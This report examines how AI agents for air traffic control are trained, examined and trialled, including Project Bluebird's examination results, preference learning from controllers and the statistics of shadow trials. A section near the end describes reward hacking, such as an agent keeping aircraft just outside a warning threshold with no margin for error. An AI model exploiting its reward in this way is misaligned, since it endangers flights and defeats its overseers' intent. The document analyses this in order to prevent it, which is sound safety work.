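The partners have not published figures that would settle it. ENAC promised results by the end of 2025 and reported only that early outcomes gave "new insights" into usability, reliability and trust. The project's list of results on CORDIS includes a validation report for the assistant, but the CORDIS summary describes only what the assistant should do and gives no acceptance rates, workload scores or counts of conflicts solved. The summary sets a target of technology readiness level 4, which means the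 assistant works in a laboratory, so most of the testing would remain even after a clear success.

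## Learning from controllers' feedback

Instructors helped Hawk's developers write rules by pointing out what it did wrong when controlling traffic. Developers can also turn such judgements into a score and train software to increase that score, without anyone having to state the rules behind the judgements. This method has worked in other fields, but there is little evidence from air traffic control, and the score may lead the software to sacrifice safety.

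### Learning from a score

An agent trained by reinforcement learning usually practises in a simulator. At each step it receives a description of the traffic, chooses an action and gets a reward. The developer normally writes the reward function, the formula that calculates this reward. Over many runs the agent shifts towards the actions that bring the highest total reward, including rewards that arrive much later. A discount factor sets how much weight later rewards get. With a factor of 0.99 and steps of six seconds, a reward ten minutes away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

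Project Bluebird used these settings in work that shows how much depends on the formula. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, trained agents to steer two aircraft through an artificial sector for half an hour of simulated time. At each step the agent could turn one aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The main part of the reward depended on an aircraft's distance *d* from the centre line of its route, in nautical miles:

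r = exp(−(d/6)²) − 1

The agent loses 0.03 points per step for an aircraft 1 NM off the line, 0.22 for one 3 NM off, and 0.94 for one 10 NM off, at the edge of the airway. It also earns bonuses at the end of the run for keeping the aircraft inside the sector and delivering them to the right exit.

The resulting agent issued 113 instructions per run on average. It turned the aircraft left and right almost continuously to hold them on the line, because the reward did not penalize instructions. A controller would not work like this, since every instruction takes up radio time and a pilot's attention, but the developers had to think of that burden and write it into the reward.

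They added a penalty that started at one point per step right after an instruction and shrank to zero over a minute. The average number of instructions fell to 14.5. As a side effect, the agent learned to issue instructions in bursts, because two instructions in consecutive steps incurred a penalty of only 6.5 points before weighting, compared with 11 for two instructions a minute apart. For example, it split a 70-degree turn into seven 10-degree turns.

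Action stacking takes advantage of these bursts. The software pauses the simulated traffic while the agent picks one action after another. It adds up identical turns for the same aircraft until the agent chooses to do nothing or moves on to the other aircraft, then issues the total as a single instruction, such as "turn right 70 degrees". This halved the average again, to 7.2. An agent trained with 37 separate actions, including turns of up to 90 degrees, needed 6.3, but the difference was not statistically significant. Stacking also worked for level changes, where it merged fifteen small steps into one climb. Agents learn faster with a short list of actions, which matters because a real controller has well over 100 possible instructions for each aircraft.

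Keeping the aircraft apart was much harder. The researchers added a safety term that penalised the agent if the two aircraft would come close without further instructions. This term had a weight of 2, compared with 1 for the centre line and 0.3 for the penalty on instructions. After about 60 hours of training, the stacked agent lost separation in one of 100 half-hour runs, compared with nine for the agent with 37 actions. Stacking clearly helped, but one loss in 100 runs is far too many, especially with only two aircraft. The stacked agent also issued an average of 81 instructions per run, or one every 22 seconds.

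Some earlier agents had higher success rates on easier tasks. *An Interactive Conflict Solver for Learning Air Traffic Conflict Resolutions*, by Tran, Pham and colleagues, cites an agent by Brittain and colleagues that resolved 99.97% of conflicts at crossings and 100% at merging points. But in the version that Carvell and colleagues describe, all the aircraft flew at the same level and the agent could only change their speed, which controllers rarely do to resolve a conflict.

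The Bluebird researchers found their weights of 2, 1 and 0.3 by trying different configurations. No controller chose these values, and few could say whether they were right, although they determine how far the agent will take an aircraft off its route to maintain separation. Preference learning tries to infer such weights from judgements that controllers can make.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

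Preference learning usually works as a loop:

1. The agent controls traffic in a simulator, and the developer saves the results.
2. An expert looks at two solutions to the same problem and says which is better.
3. A program fits a reward function that gives the preferred solutions higher totals.
4. The agent trains on the new reward function.
5. The expert compares the agent's new solutions, and the loop continues until the experts find little left to improve.

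The repetition is necessary because a better agent makes different mistakes. Early on, the experts may compare a dangerous solution with a clumsy one, which teaches the program nothing about choosing between a good solution and a slightly better one. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that the loop could train neural networks to do complex tasks, and chatbot developers have since used it widely.

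To fit the reward, the program needs an assumption about how judgements depend on it. Most researchers use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R_A and R_B are the total rewards of solutions A and B, the probability that an expert prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If two solutions have equal rewards, the expert is equally likely to choose either. If A's reward is higher by 1, the expert chooses A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. The program adjusts the reward function until these probabilities fit the recorded judgements as well as possible. For a single pair of solutions, if experts choose A in a share *p* of comparisons, the reward gap is ln(p / (1 − p)).

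Inverse reinforcement learning can use a similar assumption to learn from recorded traffic. In the maximum entropy version, a solution becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises. *Inverse Optimal Planning for Air Traffic Control* (2019) used this version to learn airport arrival routes and spacing from real flights. Unlike a recording, a comparison includes a solution that the expert rejected. The developer can also choose which two solutions to compare in order to settle a particular question, such as whether a controller made a wide turn for safety or out of habit.

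Here is an invented example. Two aircraft are on crossing routes. Solution A turns one of them early, which ensures separation but adds 4 miles. Solution B adds no distance but leaves separation to a later instruction. Controllers choose A in 8 of 10 comparisons, so the reward gap is

ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39

Suppose that other comparisons, between solutions that all ensured separation, have put the cost of extra distance at 0.2 per mile. A's 4 extra miles then cost it 0.8. For A to finish 1.39 ahead in spite of that, ensured separation must have a weight of

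1.39 + 0.8 = 2.19

At 0.2 per mile, this is equivalent to about 11 miles.

The trained agent may meet a conflict in which ensuring separation would add 12 miles. The penalty for the extra distance would be 2.4, which is more than the 2.19 assigned to ensured separation, so the agent would give up ensured separation. It would do so every time, although nobody asked the controllers about a 12-mile detour and the fitted model predicts that only 55% of them would make the same choice.

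The exchange rate of 11 miles is also based on very few answers. If controllers had chosen A in 7 of the 10 comparisons, the rate would be about 8 miles, and if they had chosen it in 9, about 15. If they had chosen A in all ten, the rate would have no finite value, and the program would keep raising the weight until it reached some limit. The formula also can't distinguish a controller who would really accept B from one who pressed the wrong button. If both votes for B were mistakes, the controllers may not be willing to give up ensured separation for any number of miles.

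### Requirements that need fixed constraints

Collecting more comparisons would make the exchange rate more precise, but the agent could still trade ensured separation for efficiency. Developers should therefore remove from the reward any requirement that a controller may not trade for efficiency and impose it as a fixed constraint. This applies to the separation minimum, ensured separation, the sector boundary, and, unless the controllers renegotiate it, the exit level agreed with the next sector. The software can remove every instruction that would break a constraint before the agent chooses, or check the finished plan and reject it if it breaks one. The assistant in the Toulouse trial already works similarly, since TESLA produces conflict-free solutions and the learned preferences only affect their order.

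An agent can still break a rule that carries a large penalty, because a penalty is not a constraint. In the action-stacking experiment, the safety term had the largest of the three weights, and the agent still lost separation. Falcon, by contrast, treats the agreed exit conditions as a constraint, and Carvell and colleagues report that instructors gave it perfect scores for coordination. The two agents did different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

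A program can easily measure whether two aircraft are 5 NM apart, but to test a constraint such as ensured separation, the developer has to decide which winds, climb rates and pilot delays a solution must allow for. If the range is too wide, no solution will pass in busy traffic, and if it is too narrow, the software will pass solutions that an instructor would fail. The developer also needs a rule for when no solution passes, as might happen after an emergency. The rule could be to choose the solution that keeps the aircraft furthest apart.

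This leaves many choices to controllers' preferences, including which aircraft to move, how early to act, and whether flying four extra miles is better than giving two extra instructions.

### A precedent from fast jets

The most detailed test of preference learning in a related field concerns pilots. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) describes an attempt to capture experts' tacit knowledge of how to fly a fast jet.

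Their agent flew a simulated jet in three tasks of 20 to 25 seconds each. It had to turn onto the path of an aircraft flying straight and follow that aircraft, chase one that moved erratically, or approach a runway. After each flight, the software collected comparisons between that flight and randomly chosen earlier ones, then updated the reward. A full training run used 1,000 comparisons across 200 flights.

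The researchers represented the reward as a tree so that people could read it. A reward tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the aircraft, such as whether its altitude is below 50, until it reaches an end point, or leaf, with a fixed reward. The program builds it as follows:

1. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to give each flight an overall score, based on the comparisons the flight won and lost.
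2. It sets the reward of each leaf to the average score of the flights that passed through it, counting each flight by the time it spent there.
3. It adds the question that leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted, choosing from 30 measurements such as distance, roll and thrust, and repeats this until no question helps.
4. It removes questions that improve the predictions too little to justify a larger tree.

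The agent used a separate model of how the jet responds to its controls. It planned ten steps ahead and chose the actions that would earn the most reward from the current tree.

The researchers generated the comparisons with formulas they wrote as stand-ins for experts, instead of asking pilots, because collecting enough real judgements would have been expensive. In the chase, for instance, the formula rewarded staying 20 units from the other aircraft with the wings level, and deducted 100 points below an altitude of 50. Because Bewley and colleagues knew the true formula, they could measure how much worse the agent did for having to learn it. On their scale, 0 means the agent did as well as one that received the formula directly, and 1 means it did no better than random flying. The table gives the median of ten training runs.

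| Task | Neural network as reward | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 |

The trees, with about 20 leaves each, performed nearly as well as neural networks, which people can't read. In the chase, the agent did slightly better with the network's learned reward than with the true formula, perhaps because the learned reward gave it more guidance along the way. Performance remained good with a quarter of the data, and with wrong answers in up to about 20% of comparisons. If each comparison took an expert one minute, 1,000 would take about 17 hours and 250 about four, which is time a service provider could spare.

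The best tree for the chase had 17 leaves, and the researchers could check it against the formula. It contained the altitude limit of 50. They traced the low reward below that limit to 49 comparisons, in each of which the flight that went too low was judged worse. But the smallest distance in any of the tree's tests was 43.3, so it had not learned that the ideal distance was 20. A developer would have much more trouble finding either fact in a neural network.

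Even with the correct limit in its reward, the agent flew below it in 8 of 500 flights, which is another reason to enforce safety limits separately. The trees for following and landing predicted the comparisons more accurately than the neural networks did, yet the agents trained on them flew slightly worse. Developers therefore have to judge a learned reward by how the agent behaves when trained on it, as well as by how well it predicts the experts' answers.

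Real controllers would be harder to learn from than these formulas. Every formula used only measurements on the program's list of 30, whereas a controller may prefer a solution because of something not on the list, such as what the next sector will accept. The researchers tested random errors and a tendency to give more weight to the end of a flight, but not experts who disagree. Each task also involved at most one other aircraft for less than half a minute, while a controller handles many aircraft whose conflicts may take a quarter of an hour to develop.

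### The nearest work with controllers

No published study appears to have trained an air traffic control agent on controllers' pairwise comparisons. The closest work is the earlier system by Tran and colleagues, which uses controllers' own solutions as feedback. A web program shows a controller five aircraft, two of them in conflict 4 to 8 minutes ahead. The controller drags a turning point, and the program immediately shows whether any conflict remains.

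The agent then practises on the same conflicts with two penalties, a large one if any aircraft come closer than the separation minimum and a smaller one that grows with the distance between the agent's turning point and the controller's. Tran and colleagues report that the controllers' solutions improved the agent's performance and made its suggestions more like a person's. However, the agent loses points for any solution that differs from the recorded one, including an equally good turn in the other direction, even though a controller asked to compare the two could have approved of both.

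Project Bluebird intends to involve experts in designing the reward. Carvell and colleagues plan to write numerical rewards, train agents on them, and revise the rewards after experts have watched the agents. They cite *Towards Transparent AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, by Elhassan Mohamed and colleagues (2026), as initial work, but describe the reward functions mainly as future work. People would revise the rewards, much as Bluebird's developers revised Hawk's rules after reading instructors' reports, whereas in preference learning a program fits the reward.

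In a follow-up study, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, the same team (Procter, De Ath et al., 2026) asked controllers to think aloud while they watched Hawk and Falcon. The display marked the aircraft that the agent treated as relevant to a chosen flight. In one case Hawk marked a slower aircraft because a faster one was catching it up, but the difference was only 12 knots, which the controllers called "basically nothing". With that difference, the faster aircraft takes five minutes to gain one mile. A developer could respond by making Hawk calculate how long the faster aircraft would take to catch up. If the controllers had only given the run a low grade, the developer would not have known whether Hawk had misjudged the traffic or chosen the wrong response to it.

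### What each kind of feedback reveals

Developers can collect feedback in several forms, and the cheapest to collect usually contain the least information.

| Feedback | What it reveals | What it costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison or ranking | Which solution is better overall | Little time per answer, but hundreds of answers | Gives no reason, and every option may be bad |
| Grade | How well a run met a standard | An expert has to watch the whole run | Does not show which decision was at fault |
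| Written or spoken comment | What was wrong, and often why | Expert time, plus a developer's time to turn it into a rule or reward | Hard to use automatically |
| Correction | What the expert would have done instead | The expert has to solve the problem | Other good solutions may look wrong |
| Accept or reject click | Whether the controller used a suggestion | Almost nothing | The same click can have many causes |

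Rankings use an expert's time well, because putting five solutions in order gives the results of ten pairwise comparisons. But neither rankings nor comparisons show whether the best solution is good enough. If both solutions in a comparison are unsafe, the expert still has to choose one, and the program then raises that solution's reward. A "neither is acceptable" button would prevent this.

Bluebird's instructors grade each area of competence in a half-hour run against a standard, using four levels from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". However, Carvell and colleagues note that a single safety error can severely lower a grade, so an agent that receives only the grade cannot tell one bad clearance from a generally unsafe way of working. The instructor's written report shows which it was.

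Corrections can also serve as comparisons. A controller who changes a suggested turn from 15 degrees to 20 has shown that they prefer 20 in that situation. The correction is more useful than a rejection, which doesn't show which other solution the controller would prefer.

It makes sense to start with controllers' comments, since they can reveal a consideration that is missing from the reward. For example, if the program does not count instructions, comparisons cannot produce a sensible weight for the radio time that instructions take. Once the list of considerations is reasonably complete, comparisons can set the weights, and grades from instructors who did not help with the training can test the result.

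### When experts disagree

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all the experts share one reward and sometimes make mistakes. If half of them always prefer a climb and the other half always prefer a turn, the pooled answers split evenly and the fitted gap between the two solutions' rewards is zero. The program then treats the two solutions as equally good for everyone, although every expert has a strong preference.

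Bewley and colleagues suggest learning a separate reward tree for each expert and comparing the trees to find biases and inconsistencies. This would need many comparisons from every person. Even MAHALO's 36 solutions per controller were too few for a personal model, and a comparison contains less information than a solution. Grouping controllers with similar preferences would be a compromise that needs fewer comparisons from each person.

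Developers also need to give each expert some comparisons twice, with the positions of the two solutions swapped, to find out whether the expert disagrees with colleagues or is just inconsistent. If experts consistently disagree about style, the tool can offer a personal setting. If they disagree about whether a solution is safe, instructors should decide using the standard they teach, rather than by majority vote. NATS instructors agreed fairly well when they graded the same runs, so a shared standard seems achievable.

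Experts' answers may also depend on what they have just seen. A controller told Procter and colleagues that "you become a lot more negative" towards an agent after it fails to plan early for a pair of aircraft, and more so when it repeats the mistake. The fitting program treats each answer as independent, so an agent's later solutions may get worse marks than they deserve. Developers can reduce this effect by shuffling the solutions and hiding which agent produced them.

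### Good outcomes from bad plans

Experts who see only how the traffic turned out may reward an agent for luck. In the invented example, solution B ends well whenever the later instruction arrives in time. In a simulator where no radio call is blocked and every pilot responds promptly, solution B may end well every time.

Instructors who assessed Bluebird's agents noticed this problem. Carvell and colleagues report that Falcon had no losses of separation in its exercises but failed to ensure separation in several situations. The comments on Hawk listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation, though it also had no losses of separation. A reward based only on actual losses of separation would have given both agents the maximum safety score.

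Other researchers have trained agents on such a reward. In the action-stacking paper, Carvell and colleagues praise a system by Vouros and colleagues for its realistic traffic and range of instructions, but criticise it for penalising only losses of separation, which allows the agent to learn solutions that controllers would consider extremely unsafe. Carvell and colleagues' safety term is better in this respect because it depends on where the aircraft would go if it received no further instructions.

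Experts can judge a plan only if they can see it. Falcon can display its plans for the chosen aircraft and every other aircraft relevant to it, but Hawk does not plan beyond its next instruction, so controllers had to infer the purpose of its instructions from what it had already done. Whole plans can be hard to read, though, and one comment to Procter and colleagues about Falcon's display was that "it is a lot to interpret". A developer could instead pause the replay at each instruction and show what would happen if the pilot responded a minute late or the aircraft climbed slowly. The expert would then judge whether the plan is robust, which the aircraft's final positions do not show.

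### Agents that exploit the reward

Training pushes an agent to exploit any difference between the reward and what the experts wanted. The bursts of small turns in the action-stacking experiment were a harmless case, and the researchers made use of them, but other cases could be dangerous. For example, if experts dislike solutions that set off conflict warnings and the program learns a penalty for each warning, the agent could earn a high reward by keeping aircraft just outside the distance that triggers a warning, with no margin for wind or a slow pilot.

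*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of an imagined trial in a London sector, warns that an agent whose reward has wrong or missing priorities will be consistently wrong in ways that are hard to detect through explanations alone. An accurate explanation would show that the agent is pursuing its reward, but the fault is in the reward itself.

Repeating the preference loop helps because experts can see the new behaviour and mark it down. Developers can also fit several reward functions to the same answers and ask the experts about solutions that the functions score differently. If an agent's reward keeps rising while grades from new experts stay level or fall, the agent is probably exploiting the reward, and further training will make it worse.

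### Learning from clicks

A tool in daily use could collect feedback with almost no extra effort by recording which suggestions controllers accept, modify or override. But these responses depend partly on which suggestions the tool shows.

In another invented example, turning an aircraft left or right would be equally good, but the tool always lists the left turn first, and a busy controller accepts the first option 8 times in 10. The Bradley–Terry model gives the left turn an advantage of ln 4 = 1.39. Concern for ensured separation produced the same gap in the earlier example, but here only the order of the list causes it. Retraining on these choices favors keeping the left turn first, and later clicks then seem to confirm that ranking.

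Rejections can mislead as well. A controller may override a good suggestion because of a phone call from the next sector, or because they would have solved the conflict differently, as some participants did in the MAHALO and ARTIMATION studies. Controllers who work with a tool for years may also come to prefer the solutions it usually offers, and then even the judgements they make without it will partly reflect its earlier suggestions.

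Developers can reduce these biases by recording everything the tool displayed and in what order, and by varying the order of solutions that have all passed the safety checks. They can treat a quick acceptance during a busy period as weak evidence and give more weight to cases where the controller changed the solution or had to correct it a few minutes later. In training sessions, they can ask controllers for their own solution before showing the tool's.

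As a further safeguard, the developers in the case study freeze the agent before the trial so that it cannot change while controllers are using it. (The scenario supposes that the agent has already passed the instructors' assessment, but the published assessments cover only Hawk and Falcon.) Freezing the agent gives the developers time to examine the recorded responses, retrain it in a simulator and test the new version before anyone relies on it. The recordings would still reflect the agent's influence on controllers, so the developers would also need some judgements from controllers who had not seen its suggestions.

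## Testing the software in simulation and beside live traffic

Once developers have frozen an agent, they need to find out whether it controls traffic as well as a person would. A mismatch between its instructions and a controller's recorded ones proves little, because controllers often solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next. A program can count losses of separation automatically, but this count misses the many unsafe plans that don't lead to one. Pepper and colleagues argue that qualified controllers must also examine the software, because automated tests cannot capture the judgements trained controllers make about a situation.

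Service providers have the same difficulty with trainees, who must demonstrate a skill that nobody can fully write down. NATS instructors watch and grade trainees in a simulator, and Project Bluebird adapted that examination for software.

### Machine Basic Training

Bluebird began with the aim of creating the first AI system to control airspace in live trials, which is bolder than passing a trainee's examination. *Propelling the application of artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, published by CANSO, the trade association of service providers, describes this vision and £3 million of public funding over five years. More than 40 experts work on the project, according to NATS's *Project Bluebird*.

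NATS trainees start with a five-month course called Area Basic. They study subjects such as weather, aircraft performance and radio procedure in the classroom, and control traffic in about 30 simulator exercises with an instructor's guidance. They speak their instructions to people who play the pilots. The exercises take place in Medway, a fictional sector that NATS designed to combine the difficulties of many real ones. Instructors grade six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. "Controlling" means giving instructions that achieve the sector's goals, with accurate turns and well-timed climbs and descents.

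British regulations determine what the course must teach. NATS has translated them into training objectives, 39 of which require a practical test instead of a written or oral one. Carvell and colleagues worked through these with controllers and instructors in 15 workshops over a year. They tried to drop only objectives that complicated the engineering and were not part of the core task of keeping aircraft apart. They call the result Machine Basic Training.

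The examination exercises stay hidden from agents, as they do from trainees. An agent controls traffic in three 30-minute runs while an instructor watches. The instructor writes a report on each run and grades every competency on the four-level scale. A certified assessor then considers the three reports together and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark, and the assessor will probably overlook a small isolated error but not a repeated one. To pass, a candidate must be rated satisfactory in every competency.

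### What the examination leaves out

Machine Basic Training does not assess communication or human factors. An agent sends its instructions as text in a fixed format, and the simulator accepts several at once, so the agent never has to wait for a free frequency or notice that a pilot has read back the wrong level. Controllers in busy sectors constantly do both. Human factors covers a trainee's attitude to training and resilience after mistakes, and Carvell and colleagues leave defining a machine equivalent to future work.

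The examination covers coordination only in part. The agent has to deliver each aircraft at an exit level and position fixed in advance. It cannot resolve a conflict by negotiating with the next sector, as controllers often do. Testers can also switch off the wind if an agent cannot deal with it.

An agent that passed would therefore have shown less than a trainee who passed, and the trainee would still be far from qualified. Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers* says full training takes three years. But the examination is a much better test than most research uses, because people who had no part in building the agent judge it by the standard they apply to their own students.

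### Two rounds of results

Hawk, which follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon, which searches for an efficient plan, were tested in the examination in January 2025. Hawk was tested again in August after its developers revised it. In the table, "pass" means the assessor found the competency satisfactory.

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
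| Falcon, January | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Hawk's developers used the assessor's written reports to fix specific faults. In January, three aircraft left the sector at the wrong level. One was so far from its level that it affected two other sectors, and the assessor noted that Hawk had not tried to make it circle to lose height. The developers gave exit levels a higher priority, and in August every aircraft reached its agreed level. The assessor had also found that Hawk planned for the short term and did not always consider the wider traffic. The developers made it detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner, and in the next report the assessor described consistent forward planning.

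Some of this improvement may be specific to the examination. Carvell and colleagues describe only three examination exercises, so Hawk was apparently tested on the same ones twice. Its developers had also read detailed reports on the first attempt before the second. Testing Hawk on new hidden exercises would show how much of the improvement carries over to other traffic.

The January results may also understate what one of the agents could do. NATS's research lead, Richard Cannon, says in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI* that the team had to limit how far ahead the agent planned so that it could keep up with the examination in real time. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon blames a lack of processing power rather than the agent's method. He may be right, but a controller also has to decide in time, and the agent's ability to do so remains unproven until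 faster code passes the same test.

Hawk's second result included a fail in the competency that matters most, for the unsafe clearance and the six failures to ensure separation mentioned earlier. Pepper and colleagues describe the result as close to a pass, but that is true only if each competency counts equally.

A count of collisions or losses of separation is unlikely to reveal such errors in so short a test. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one in 200 failures to ensure separation leads to an actual loss, when a pilot responds late or another call blocks the frequency. An agent with six such failures in an examination would then have a 97% chance of finishing without a loss. But six failures in 90 minutes is four an hour, or 96 a day, so in a sector where traffic was always as demanding as in the examination, the agent would lose separation about every two days.

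In more recent observations by Procter and colleagues, controllers who watched Hawk and Falcon also often judged the agents to be below the standard of good controlling. In one case, Hawk kept an aircraft on a heading long after it could have resumed its own route, and the controllers could not work out why. They called this "over controlling". It was safe, but they trusted the agent less because a competent colleague would not have done it.

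Pepper and colleagues count five mature agents built with Bluebird's simulator, but the published examination results cover only these two. Other researchers cannot repeat the examination because its exercises belong to NATS. They can still test agents in *BluebirdATC*, Project Bluebird's open-source version of the simulator, and Carvell and colleagues intend to publish equivalent exercises.

### Whether instructors agree

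Hawk's improvement could be due to a more lenient instructor if grades depended mainly on who gave them. To test whether they did, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 recorded runs of about 30 minutes, some by trainees and some by agents.

The researchers used two statistics to measure how much the instructors agreed. Spearman's rho compares how two instructors rank the same runs, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. It averaged 0.59 over all pairs of instructors. Kendall's W measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, and it was 0.64. When the researchers shuffled the grades at random many times, agreement was always clearly lower, so chance does not explain the result.

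The second figure adds little to the first, because one can nearly be calculated from the other. For *m* instructors who grade the same runs, the average rho is

(m × W − 1) / (m − 1) = (7 × 0.64 − 1) / 6 = 0.58

An average of 0.59 is good enough when a group of instructors grades each run, but rather low when one instructor does. If rho is treated as the reliability of a single instructor's grades, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of seven instructors a reliability of 7 × 0.59 / (1 + 6 × 0.59) = 0.91. In the examination, however, one instructor watches each run, although the assessor's review of all three reports partly makes up for this. A developer who wanted to detect a small improvement between two versions of an agent would need several instructors to grade each run.

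Instructors graded agents about as consistently as they graded trainees. This suggests that the agents did not behave so strangely that the grading scheme stopped working. The instructors could still share a bias, since they would also agree with one another if they all marked agents too harshly.

### Whether the simulator is accurate enough

An examination in an inaccurate simulator could be easier or harder than the real one. For instance, if a simulated aircraft climbs too fast, a conflict the exercise's designers intended may never occur. Bluebird runs its tests in a digital twin, a simulator that its developers build from real airspace data and check against those data. The twin draws on data from more than 20 million flights since 2016.

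To check the practice exercises, Pepper and colleagues took the logs of trainees' sessions in NATS's own simulator. They started the twin from the same positions, issued the same clearances at the same times, and every six seconds measured how far each aircraft was from its logged position. Instructors had suggested that errors of up to 2.5 NM horizontally and 500 feet vertically would hardly affect the conflicts in an exercise. The average errors in all 31 practice exercises were well below both limits.

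Carvell and colleagues did the same for the three examination exercises, using 46 sessions. The average horizontal error was between 0.17 and 0.26 NM, and the average vertical error was between 10 and 37 feet. In the worst exercise, 7.9% of aircraft exceeded a limit, and the researchers checked by hand that these errors did not create or remove a conflict. The limits are generous, because if two aircraft were each 2.5 NM off in opposite directions, their separation would be wrong by 5 NM, the entire minimum. But the average horizontal errors were only about a tenth of the horizontal limit.

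These checks show that the twin reproduces the college's simulator, as the examination requires, but not whether it reproduces real flights. For real traffic, the twin generates a range of plausible paths for each type of aircraft instead of a single prediction. Pepper and colleagues compared the descent times of real Boeing 737-800s with those the twin generated. By one measure, the two distributions differed by 31.8 seconds, which is roughly how far the generated times would have to shift, on average, to match the real ones. No regulator has yet said how small this figure has to be.

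*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) organises such evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a general claim into smaller, testable ones. The general claim is that the twin is accurate enough for training and testing agents. Four arguments support it, covering the incoming data, the virtual airspace, the predicted paths and the agents, and each depends on the one before.

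An example from Keane and colleagues shows why every link needs checking. NATS's records sometimes show "descend now" when the controller had told the pilot to descend when ready. A simulated aircraft that followed the record would descend too early, and a tester might blame the path prediction for an error in the data. The team uses radar data to see how long the pilot waited and corrects the record. The twin also cannot yet simulate holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly at or above a speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. The team does not yet claim to have proved the twin fit for its purpose.

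NATS (2026) reports that it has already used the technology for a less demanding task, assessing human applicants in autumn 2025 with BLADE, a platform based on the twin.

### Shadow trials

In a shadow trial, the software receives live traffic data and makes decisions, but nobody sends them to the aircraft. The trial shows whether the software can keep up with live traffic and exposes it to conditions that a prepared exercise may lack, such as late radar updates, missing flight plans and the full mix of traffic on an ordinary day. Keane and colleagues point out that the twin has to use weather forecasts during a live trial, whereas for past traffic it can use a reconstruction of the actual wind. They also want it to give a warning when data arrive too late or when the traffic is outside the range for which anyone has checked its predictions.

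The weakness of a shadow trial is that the traffic responds only to the human controller. Suppose the software decides to turn aircraft B left, and a minute later the controller climbs aircraft A instead. The conflict disappears, and nobody learns whether the turn would have worked. The software then makes its next decision in a situation the controller created. Its own earlier decisions never affect the traffic, so the trial can miss the build-up of small errors that makes copied behaviour unreliable.

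Bluebird's design avoids part of this problem. Its agent would instruct simulated copies of the real aircraft in the twin, according to Karp and Iannotta, and the researchers would compare the results with those of the controllers at Swanwick, where London Area Control is based. When an aircraft enters the agent's sector, the twin stops replaying its real path and simulates its response to the agent's instructions. Data would flow only out of the operations room, so the agent's instructions could not reach real aircraft.

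The agent would then have to deal with the consequences of its own decisions within its sector, but the surrounding traffic would continue as it did in reality. If the agent delivered an aircraft three minutes early, the next sector's controller would not object, because that controller would have seen only the real aircraft, which did not arrive early. The comparison could also be unfair, since the human controllers would have dealt with real pilots and the agent with simulated ones. The researchers could put the controllers' decisions through the same simulation, because the twin can run simulated aircraft under recorded clearances. But if the simulated aircraft drifted from the real ones' paths, a controller watching them would have changed those clearances.

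In an earlier trial with recorded traffic, human controllers instead handled the neighbouring sector and could respond to what the agent did. The agent controlled the London Middle sector, between 20,000 and 30,000 feet, while the humans controlled the sector above it and commented on the agent's work. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", but without figures this is weak evidence.

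The live trial was due in 2026. Karp and Iannotta reported that the hardware and software for the data feed would be in place by Easter 2025. In January 2026, Keane and colleagues still described the trial as an aim. They had recently gained access to live data and were developing the twin's ability to use it. No account of the trial appears to have been published by early December, and Procter and colleagues' November paper covers only simulated exercises. The trial may have taken place without an announcement, but there is no published result to judge the agents by. Silicon UK reports that the project is due to end this year.

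### How many clean hours are enough

Even a perfect shadow trial would say little about rare failures unless it lasted a very long time. Suppose that an agent loses separation at a constant average rate of *λ* times an hour and that each loss is independent of the others. The probability of no losses in *n* hours is

P = e^(−λn)

A tester who sees no losses can ask how high the rate could be before such a clean record became unlikely, say with a probability below 5%. Setting *P* to 0.05 gives

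λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this shortcut for the 95% upper bound the rule of three. Bluebird's examination lasts 1.5 hours, so completing it without a loss of separation shows only that the agent probably loses separation fewer than 3 / 1.5 = 2 times an hour. A rate anywhere near that bound would be unacceptable in a human controller.

| Test without a single loss | Hours in one sector | 95% upper bound |
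|---|---|---|
| Machine Basic Training examination | 1.5 | 2 an hour |
| One sector for 30 days | 720 | 1 in 240 hours |
| One sector for a year | 8,760 | 1 in 2,920 hours |
| Ten sectors for a year | 87,600 | 1 in 29,200 hours |
| One sector for 34 years | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 hours |

London usually has between 5 and 15 sectors open, so a shadow trial of the whole centre could collect 300,000 hours in three or four years. But the software would have to stay the same throughout, because hours collected before a change are not direct evidence about the new version. Developers who fix each fault they find may never finish the trial. Quiet nights also add hours without testing the software much.

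A single loss of separation raises the bound from 3 / *n* to 4.74 / *n*. If an agent lost separation once in 100 half-hour runs (50 hours), for example, we could conclude only that it probably loses separation less than once in about ten hours.

Official safety targets are much stricter than one failure in 100,000 hours, although they count accidents rather than losses of separation. EUROCONTROL's safety requirement ESARR 4, from 2001, allows air traffic management to contribute directly to at most 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours. In a sector that contains ten aircraft on average, each hour of operation adds ten flight hours, so the limit is one accident in about 6.5 million sector hours. Showing directly that the software meets this limit would take more than 19 million sector hours without an accident, or about 2,200 years in one sector. The International Civil Aviation Organization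 (ICAO) uses a target of five fatal accidents per billion flight hours for collisions due to a loss of separation in any one dimension, such as height. Testing against that target in the same way would take nearly 7,000 years.

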